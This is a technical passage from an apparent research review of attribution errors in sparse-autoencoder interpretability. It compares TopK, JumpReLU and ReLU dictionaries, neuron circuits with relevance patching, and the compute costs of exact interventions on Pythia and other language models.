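In these tests, the margin graph was mostly no faster than exact recomputation. On an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, 48 interventions at one position took 10.3 milliseconds with the margin graph and 2.9 milliseconds by exact recomputation. The standard graph took 10.2 milliseconds, so selecting features again added almost no time, and most of the time was spent computing derivatives. Exact recomputation was still faster at 768 interventions, the largest number Li timed. On an Apple M4 processor, the margin graph matched the speed of exact recomputation at 192 interventions.

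Li advises anyone who needs only the changed coefficients to recompute them. But Li's timings come from a case that favours recomputation. They cover only the effect of one feature on the next layer, through one block of a very small model, at one position, with the earlier tokens held fixed. Nanda estimated that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster for finding the effects of all a model's attention heads, at every position, on one final metric. Attribution can still save that much in a broad search.

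### Comparing graphs from two training runs

The cutoff also affects comparisons between SAEs. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points learn partly different features, so a researcher can't match their graphs feature by feature. Li wrote the encoder and decoder vectors of one SAE as combinations of up to 32 vectors from the other to translate one SAE's graph into the other's features.

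The translation reproduced 85 percent of the first graph, measured by the squared size of its edges, when it used every feature of the second SAE. This fell to 47 percent when it used only the active features, as an ordinary attribution graph does. Adding back the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73 percent of the drop, compared with 11 percent for a random tenth.

Li concludes that the lost part lies just below the cutoff, but "just below" is a fairly wide band: a tenth of the inactive features is about 1,600, or 50 times the number of active ones. Still, two graphs of the same computation can look different because a direction that both SAEs represent falls above the cutoff in one and below it in the other. SAEs with the same starting point but trained on data in different orders lost almost as much, 34 percentage points instead of 38.

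### Better coefficients, worse outputs

Li next tested whether more accurate coefficients also predict what the model does. The task was subject-verb agreement with a distracting second noun, as in "The author near the cabinets", where the model should prefer "is" to "are". The metric was the correct verb's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) minus the incorrect verb's. Li scaled each active feature at the last position of 200 prompts and recorded the true change in the metric. Of the 9,600 interventions, Li kept the 4,893 with a change of at least 0.034.

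Li then ran the model from layer 4 with each method's predicted coefficients in place of the old ones, keeping the SAE's error term at its value from before the intervention.

| Coefficients written into layer 4 | Mean error in the predicted change, in logits |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| Standard graph plus random inactive features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact coefficients | 0.269 |
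| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The margin graph's error was nearly twice the standard graph's and larger than the error from predicting no change. Li had decided beforehand to count the margin graph as a success only if its error was at least 20 percent lower than the standard graph's, and it failed to meet that criterion at all three scaling factors.

The row for the exact coefficients shows that they still did worse than no change, even though they contain no prediction error. The poor result therefore comes mainly from holding the error term fixed. Jumps in the coefficients are normally cancelled by jumps in the error term, but writing in the new coefficients with the old error term leaves the coefficient jumps uncancelled. When Li wrote in the exact coefficients together with the updated error term, the model reproduced the true change in the output up to rounding.

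The uncancelled jump is large. If one feature replaces another at a cutoff of 0.52, and their decoder directions are perpendicular unit vectors, the reconstruction moves by about 0.52 × √2 = 0.74, even if the intervention barely changed any score. Across the public TopK pairs, the features that switched changed the reconstruction by a median of 1.25 to 1.72 times the length of the activation vector's whole change. For the ReLU pair, the median was 0.045 times.

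The standard graph did well because it left out both the jump in the coefficients and the opposite jump in the error term, and these omissions offset each other. It is less clear why adding the features that the margin graph predicted would switch on raised the standard graph's error to 0.247, while adding the same number of random features raised it only to 0.185. Features near the cutoff are probably more relevant to the text than random ones, so getting the size of their contribution wrong may shift the verb's logit more.

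If a researcher predicted the error term too, selecting features again would not change the forecast of the output. The error term would include any part of the predicted change in the activation vector that the predicted coefficients leave out, so later layers would receive the same total whichever graph the researcher used.

Whether the margin graph's result counts as a failure also depends on which intervention a researcher wants to predict. Li compared every method with the original model's response, in which the error term changes. Marks and colleagues instead define the exact effect of an edge in a sparse feature circuit with the error node held at its clean value. Under that definition, the target includes the full jump. The margin graph's coefficients are much closer to the exact ones, so it would probably do better than the standard graph, though Li didn't test this.

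The same problem affects predictions that pass through several SAEs. Li predicted coefficients two layers ahead by converting the middle SAE's predicted coefficients back into an activation change and passing that change through the next block. The median error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. Even with exact middle coefficients, the error was 0.996, because this method discards the change in the middle SAE's error term. Carrying the derivative through both blocks, bypassing the middle SAE, and applying TopK once at the end gave an error of 0.053.

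The output test covers one pair of SAEs and one task. Li planned a second task, repeating a sequence from earlier in the prompt, but Pythia-70M was too poor at it to be worth testing. The size of the effect could differ for other SAEs and tasks, but it should have the same cause, since the cancellation between coefficients and error term holds for any SAE.

### Evidence from JumpReLU and larger models

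Li tested models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, and every SAE with a discontinuous activation in the study used TopK with k no higher than 32. Li's proof of exactness also applies to JumpReLU, but as of December 2026 no published work appears to have repeated the measurements on a JumpReLU SAE or on a model with billions of parameters. Studies of how easily features switch on or off without intervention provide some indirect evidence.

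In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts and checked whether the features active on the original stayed active. They used a public JumpReLU SAE on Gemma 2 9B, a model more than 100 times the size of Pythia-70M. Paraphrasing switched off 62 percent of the active features closest to their thresholds and 1.5 percent of those farthest away. Their figures imply that about 24 percent of all active features switched off. In a TopK SAE on GPT-2 small with k = 128, 94 percent of the active features nearest the cutoff switched off, compared with 0.6 percent of those farthest from it.

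Margins therefore also predict switching in a JumpReLU SAE on a fairly large model. But rewording a text disturbs thousands of scores at once, so we can't apply these rates to ablating a single feature. The study also didn't measure attribution errors.

Huang and colleagues also varied k on GPT-2 small. As k rose from 32 to 128, the share of inputs with a gap of less than 0.01 at the cutoff rose from 10 to 54 percent. Changing the number of features in the SAE made almost no difference. *Qwen-Scope*, with k of 50 or 100, might therefore have more near-ties than Li's SAEs, though not necessarily larger errors. Huang and colleagues note that at high k the kth largest score is often negative. When it is, a feature switches on as its score passes zero, so its activation rises from zero without a jump.

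In the same GPT-2 setting, training the SAE with a penalty on narrow gaps halved the share of near-ties but quadrupled the reconstruction error and made features less stable under paraphrase.

Baker and Yuxiao Li (2025) compared the selection rules more directly in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with random noise added to the encoder scores before selection, then ran the same token through each SAE twice. At the lowest noise level, the two passes shared about 45 percent of their active features with TopK and about 83 percent with JumpReLU. BatchTopK, which they tested with its batch-wide competition still in place, was less stable than TopK.

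A likely reason is that whether a JumpReLU feature is active doesn't depend on the values of the other features. If so, Li's switching rates may be too high for JumpReLU SAEs. However, Baker and Li's conditions were far from normal use. They studied a one-layer model with an eighth of all features active, and even their lowest noise was hundreds of times the typical gap at the cutoff in an ordinary TopK SAE.

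Two recent corrections for attribution patching leave sparse features to future work. *When Attribution Patching Lies* adds a second-derivative term and doesn't measure how much error an SAE's encoder contributes. That term can't recover a jump, because a JumpReLU or TopK coefficient has a constant slope on each side of the threshold, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) runs exact interventions on a few components and uses their typical error to adjust the remaining estimates. This could work for errors that most components share, but a jump affects only the features that cross their thresholds on a given prompt, so a typical error would probably miss it. Over many prompts of one task, the method instead learns each component's recurring error, which might capture the jump in a feature that switches the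 same way on almost every prompt.

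## Can the jump be avoided with other units or exact interventions?

The jump comes from the selection rule, so a researcher can avoid it by analysing units without a hard threshold, such as ReLU SAE features or the model's own neurons. However, ReLU SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately, and neurons are harder to interpret. A researcher can also keep a hard-threshold SAE and use gradients only to decide which exact interventions to run, but this misses important features whose gradient score is zero.

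### ReLU dictionaries

On the ReLU pair that Li tested, the first-order error after zeroing a feature was about a tenth of the error on a TopK pair at the same layers. The drawback is that ReLU SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) evaluated SAEs with 4,096 features each, which the benchmark project SAEBench had trained on one layer of Pythia-160M. The last column of the table shows how much the model's prediction loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the true activation.

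| SAE | Active features | Squared error (× 100) | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 44 | 3.68 | 0.728 |
| JumpReLU | 38 | 2.62 | 0.365 |
| TopK | 40 | 2.50 | 0.339 |
| ReLU | 122 | 2.60 | 0.404 |
| JumpReLU | 155 | 1.34 | 0.116 |
| TopK | 160 | 1.30 | 0.125 |

With about 40 active features, the ReLU SAE had a squared error 40 percent higher than the JumpReLU SAE and degraded the model's predictions twice as much. The ReLU SAE needed 122 active features to match the JumpReLU SAE's reconstruction with 38. Switching to ReLU therefore means either a larger error node or about three times as many features to interpret.

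The public TopK SAEs in Li's study also reconstructed activations better than the public ReLU SAEs, with fewer active features. The ReLU pair left 17 and 22 percent of the variance unexplained at its two layers with about 87 active features, while the TopK pair left 13 and 16 percent with 16. This comparison is weaker because the training recipes differed.

Better training might recover some of what an SAE loses without a jump. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Gated SAEs and end-to-end training each roughly halve the number of active features that a basic ReLU SAE needs. End-to-end training optimizes the SAE to preserve the model's output, which doesn't require a hard threshold. But the paper found no matched comparison of the two methods and no test of them together.

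An experiment by Yin and colleagues also suggests that much of the advantage comes from the jump itself. They replaced ReLU with a trainable curve shared by all features, a ratio of two polynomials cut off at zero. The curve started out identical to ReLU, and they then trained the whole SAE further. In the ReLU SAE with 122 active features, this lowered the squared error from 2.60 to 1.69, while the same extra training with the curve fixed as a ReLU lowered it only to 2.54. At around 40 and 80 active features, the trainable curve closed about 80 percent of the gap between ReLU and TopK. During training, the curve developed what they call "a smooth jump" at zero. The gain was smaller on a ReLU SAE for GPT-2 small, where the error fell by only 3 percent.

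Because the new curve is continuous, integrated gradients would recover the whole rise, given enough sample points. A single gradient would still miss most of it when the score starts below a steep rise. In the versions that Yin and colleagues started from JumpReLU SAEs, the rise was initially only about a thirtieth as wide as the standard deviation of the encoder scores. They tested reconstruction but not attribution, so it is unknown whether these SAEs have smaller attribution errors.

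Even a plain ReLU can produce large attribution errors when the contributions to its input nearly cancel. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* describes a ReLU feature in GPT-2 Small that is active inside square brackets. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an opening-bracket feature contributes 314 percent of this feature's coefficient at the token "3", and a closing-bracket feature cancels most of the excess. With attention held fixed, removing the opening-bracket feature lowers the ReLU's input by 3.14 times the coefficient. First-order attribution predicts an equal drop in the coefficient, which is more than three times the actual drop because the coefficient cannot fall below zero.

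### The model's own neurons

An MLP expands its input into a long list of numbers, the neurons, and applies a nonlinear function to them. A matrix called the down-projection then mixes the neurons into an output vector, which the MLP adds to the residual stream. In current language models, these neurons vary smoothly with the input. They also leave no reconstruction error, because they are part of the model and not an approximation of it.

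In earlier work, neuron circuits were much larger than feature circuits. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) found that it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement, while about 100 SAE features explained most of it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) closed this gap on the larger Llama 3.1 8B with two changes.

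The first change was to use the neurons before the down-projection. Previous comparisons had used the individual numbers in the MLP's output, after the down-projection has mixed the neurons together. The change made circuits about 100 times smaller at similar performance. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a distinct role.

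The second change was to replace integrated gradients with relevance patching (RelP). RelP multiplies a change by a slope, as attribution patching does, but takes the slope from a simplified model in which the attention weights, the normalisation factor and part of each nonlinear function are held fixed. For example, many models use SiLU(x) = x × σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid, and RelP treats σ(x) as a constant. At x = 2, the output is 1.76 and the ordinary slope is 1.09, so the ordinary prediction for setting x to zero is −2.18. RelP's slope is σ(2) = 0.88, which gives −1.76, the true change.

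Many MLPs also multiply two such quantities together, and RelP halves the gradient through each. If the quantities are 2 and 3, multiplying each by its ordinary gradient gives 6 and 6, which add up to 12, twice the product. With the gradients halved, the results are 3 and 3, which add up to the product, 6.

RelP needs no more passes than attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts that the model should complete with the right name. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. Arora and colleagues found that RelP had the same average score as ordinary attribution patching on a public benchmark that scores edges between whole attention heads and MLPs.

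RelP wouldn't solve the problem of the jump in an SAE, because treating the on-off part of JumpReLU as a constant gives the same slopes as automatic differentiation: 1 for an active feature and 0 for an inactive one.

Arora and colleagues tested circuits on the subject-verb agreement sentences from Marks and colleagues, using 300 prompt pairs of each type to find a circuit and 40 to test it. They repeated the earlier test of replacing all activations outside the circuit with their averages, and also did the same to the circuit itself, which should remove the model's preference for the correct verb. With RelP, about 200 neurons did almost perfectly on both tests, similar to circuits built from Llama Scope's SAE features. The SAE circuits could include error nodes, which each count as one node but contain a whole vector, so the comparison may have favoured the SAEs. Neurons were also competitive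 with Google's JumpReLU features on two Gemma 2 models.

The older result for Pythia-70M already used RelP, so something else must explain the improvement over it, such as the choice of neurons or the newer model. Arora and colleagues suggest that recent MLP designs may make neurons sparser.

They also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method selected 257 neurons for this question. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

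First-order predictions can still be inaccurate for smooth neurons. If x rises from −5 to 3, SiLU rises by 2.89, but the ordinary slope at −5 predicts a change of −0.21 and RelP predicts +0.05. As with an inactive SAE feature, the starting slope misses nearly all of the rise. Integrated gradients can recover it here, though, because SiLU has no jump.

### The case for features

The main argument for SAE features is that people can understand them more easily. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared neurons with Google's JumpReLU features on factual recall in two Gemma 2 models. They asked GPT-4o-mini to predict when each unit would be active and measured how well its predictions correlated with the unit's real activity. Features from the residual stream after the MLP scored about 0.6, roughly four times the score for neurons. Neurons also tended to be active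 on unrelated facts, while features mostly stayed off.

Zeroing the most active feature lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 60 percent, around three times the effect of a single neuron. This comparison is less convincing than the interpretability scores because Chen and colleagues chose the neurons with an older method instead of RelP. They also ablated features by replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction, so the SAE's error may have contributed to the effect.

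Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In their edge tests, preserving just over 80 percent of the model's performance took about 100,000 edges. Using neurons avoids jumps and reconstruction error, but a researcher still has to group and describe the neurons.

### Using gradients as a shortlist

Nanda's two-stage search keeps the SAE features and uses gradients to choose which ones to test exactly. It saves a lot of compute when the goal is to find which active features affect the output. In the earlier Qwen3-8B example, scoring all the active features with gradients takes about as much compute as three forward passes, so a search that then ablates the top 1,000 takes about 1,003 passes instead of 360,000.

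The search can miss edges with large effects because it ranks edges by score. The edge from the plural-noun feature u to the plural-verb feature v had a true effect of 0.8 but a score of zero, because v was inactive on "The teacher". An edge with a score of only 0.01 would rank above it. A longer list barely helps, because the edge to v is tied at zero with the edges from u to all the other inactive features.

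A researcher can use a second prompt to put v on the list. Listing every feature active on either prompt includes v regardless of its score, because v is active on "The teachers". Another option is to average the gradients from the two prompts, as *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) does for connections between model components. The slope from u to v is 0 on one prompt and 0.6 on the other, so the average slope and the new edge score are both 0.3. Averaging takes one extra backward pass. Neither approach finds a feature that is inactive on both prompts.

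For those, a researcher can use a single forward pass to find the inactive features closest to their thresholds, and add them. In the test by Li described earlier, this ranking was right only 43 percent of the time. Also using the predicted change in each score raised this to 85 percent, but Li knew how many features to choose, which a researcher normally wouldn't.

The table gives the estimated compute needed for an exact test of every listed edge, for one position and two neighbouring Pythia-70M SAEs with 16 active features each. Venhoff and colleagues count two forward passes per edge. Here, the first pass changes an earlier feature and records the new values of the later ones, and the second inserts one of those values and measures the metric. All edges from the same earlier feature can share the first pass.

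| Features on the list | Edges | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Active on this prompt | 16 × 16 = 256 | 16 + 256 = 272 |
| Active on either of two prompts | Up to 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 32 + 1,024 = 1,056 |
| Active, plus the 50 later features closest to switching on | 16 × 66 = 1,056 | 16 + 1,056 = 1,072 |
| Active earlier features and all later features | 16 × 32,768 = 524,288 | 16 + 524,288 = 524,304 |

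In this small case, a researcher doesn't have to guess which features are about to switch on, because the first 16 passes show every later feature that does. On Li's main pair, ablations that changed the selection switched on about two features on average, so testing those edges takes roughly 32 more passes, for a total of 304. This is only 12 percent more passes than testing the active features alone, and it accounts for every feature that a single ablation switches on between these two layers.

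The approach doesn't scale to a whole model, because it needs a forward pass for every earlier feature. On the Qwen3-8B prompt, that would again be 360,000 passes. A researcher would first have to narrow down the earlier features, for example by their estimated effect on the output.

### Choosing a method for the question

Gradients are a good first step for ranking active features by their effect on an output, even with a hard-threshold SAE, provided that the gradients bypass any later SAEs. Integrated gradients can reduce the remaining error from curvature, and exact ablations can then measure the effects of the top candidates.

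To find what switches a feature on, a researcher should differentiate its encoder score instead of its coefficient. Comparing each earlier feature's contribution with the margin shows which ones might switch it on, and exact interventions can confirm which ones do. If the researcher doesn't yet know which inactive feature matters, a contrasting prompt is the most practical place to start.

The best way to predict the effect of a specific edit is usually to make the edit and run the model. One forward pass accounts for every feature that switches, and Li found it faster than the approximation in most of the cases timed. Approximations are useful when there are too many possible edits to run. To predict the later coefficients, the researcher should estimate the encoder scores and apply the selection rule again. To predict the output, following the gradient through the original model is safer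 than inserting predicted coefficients alongside an error term from before the edit.
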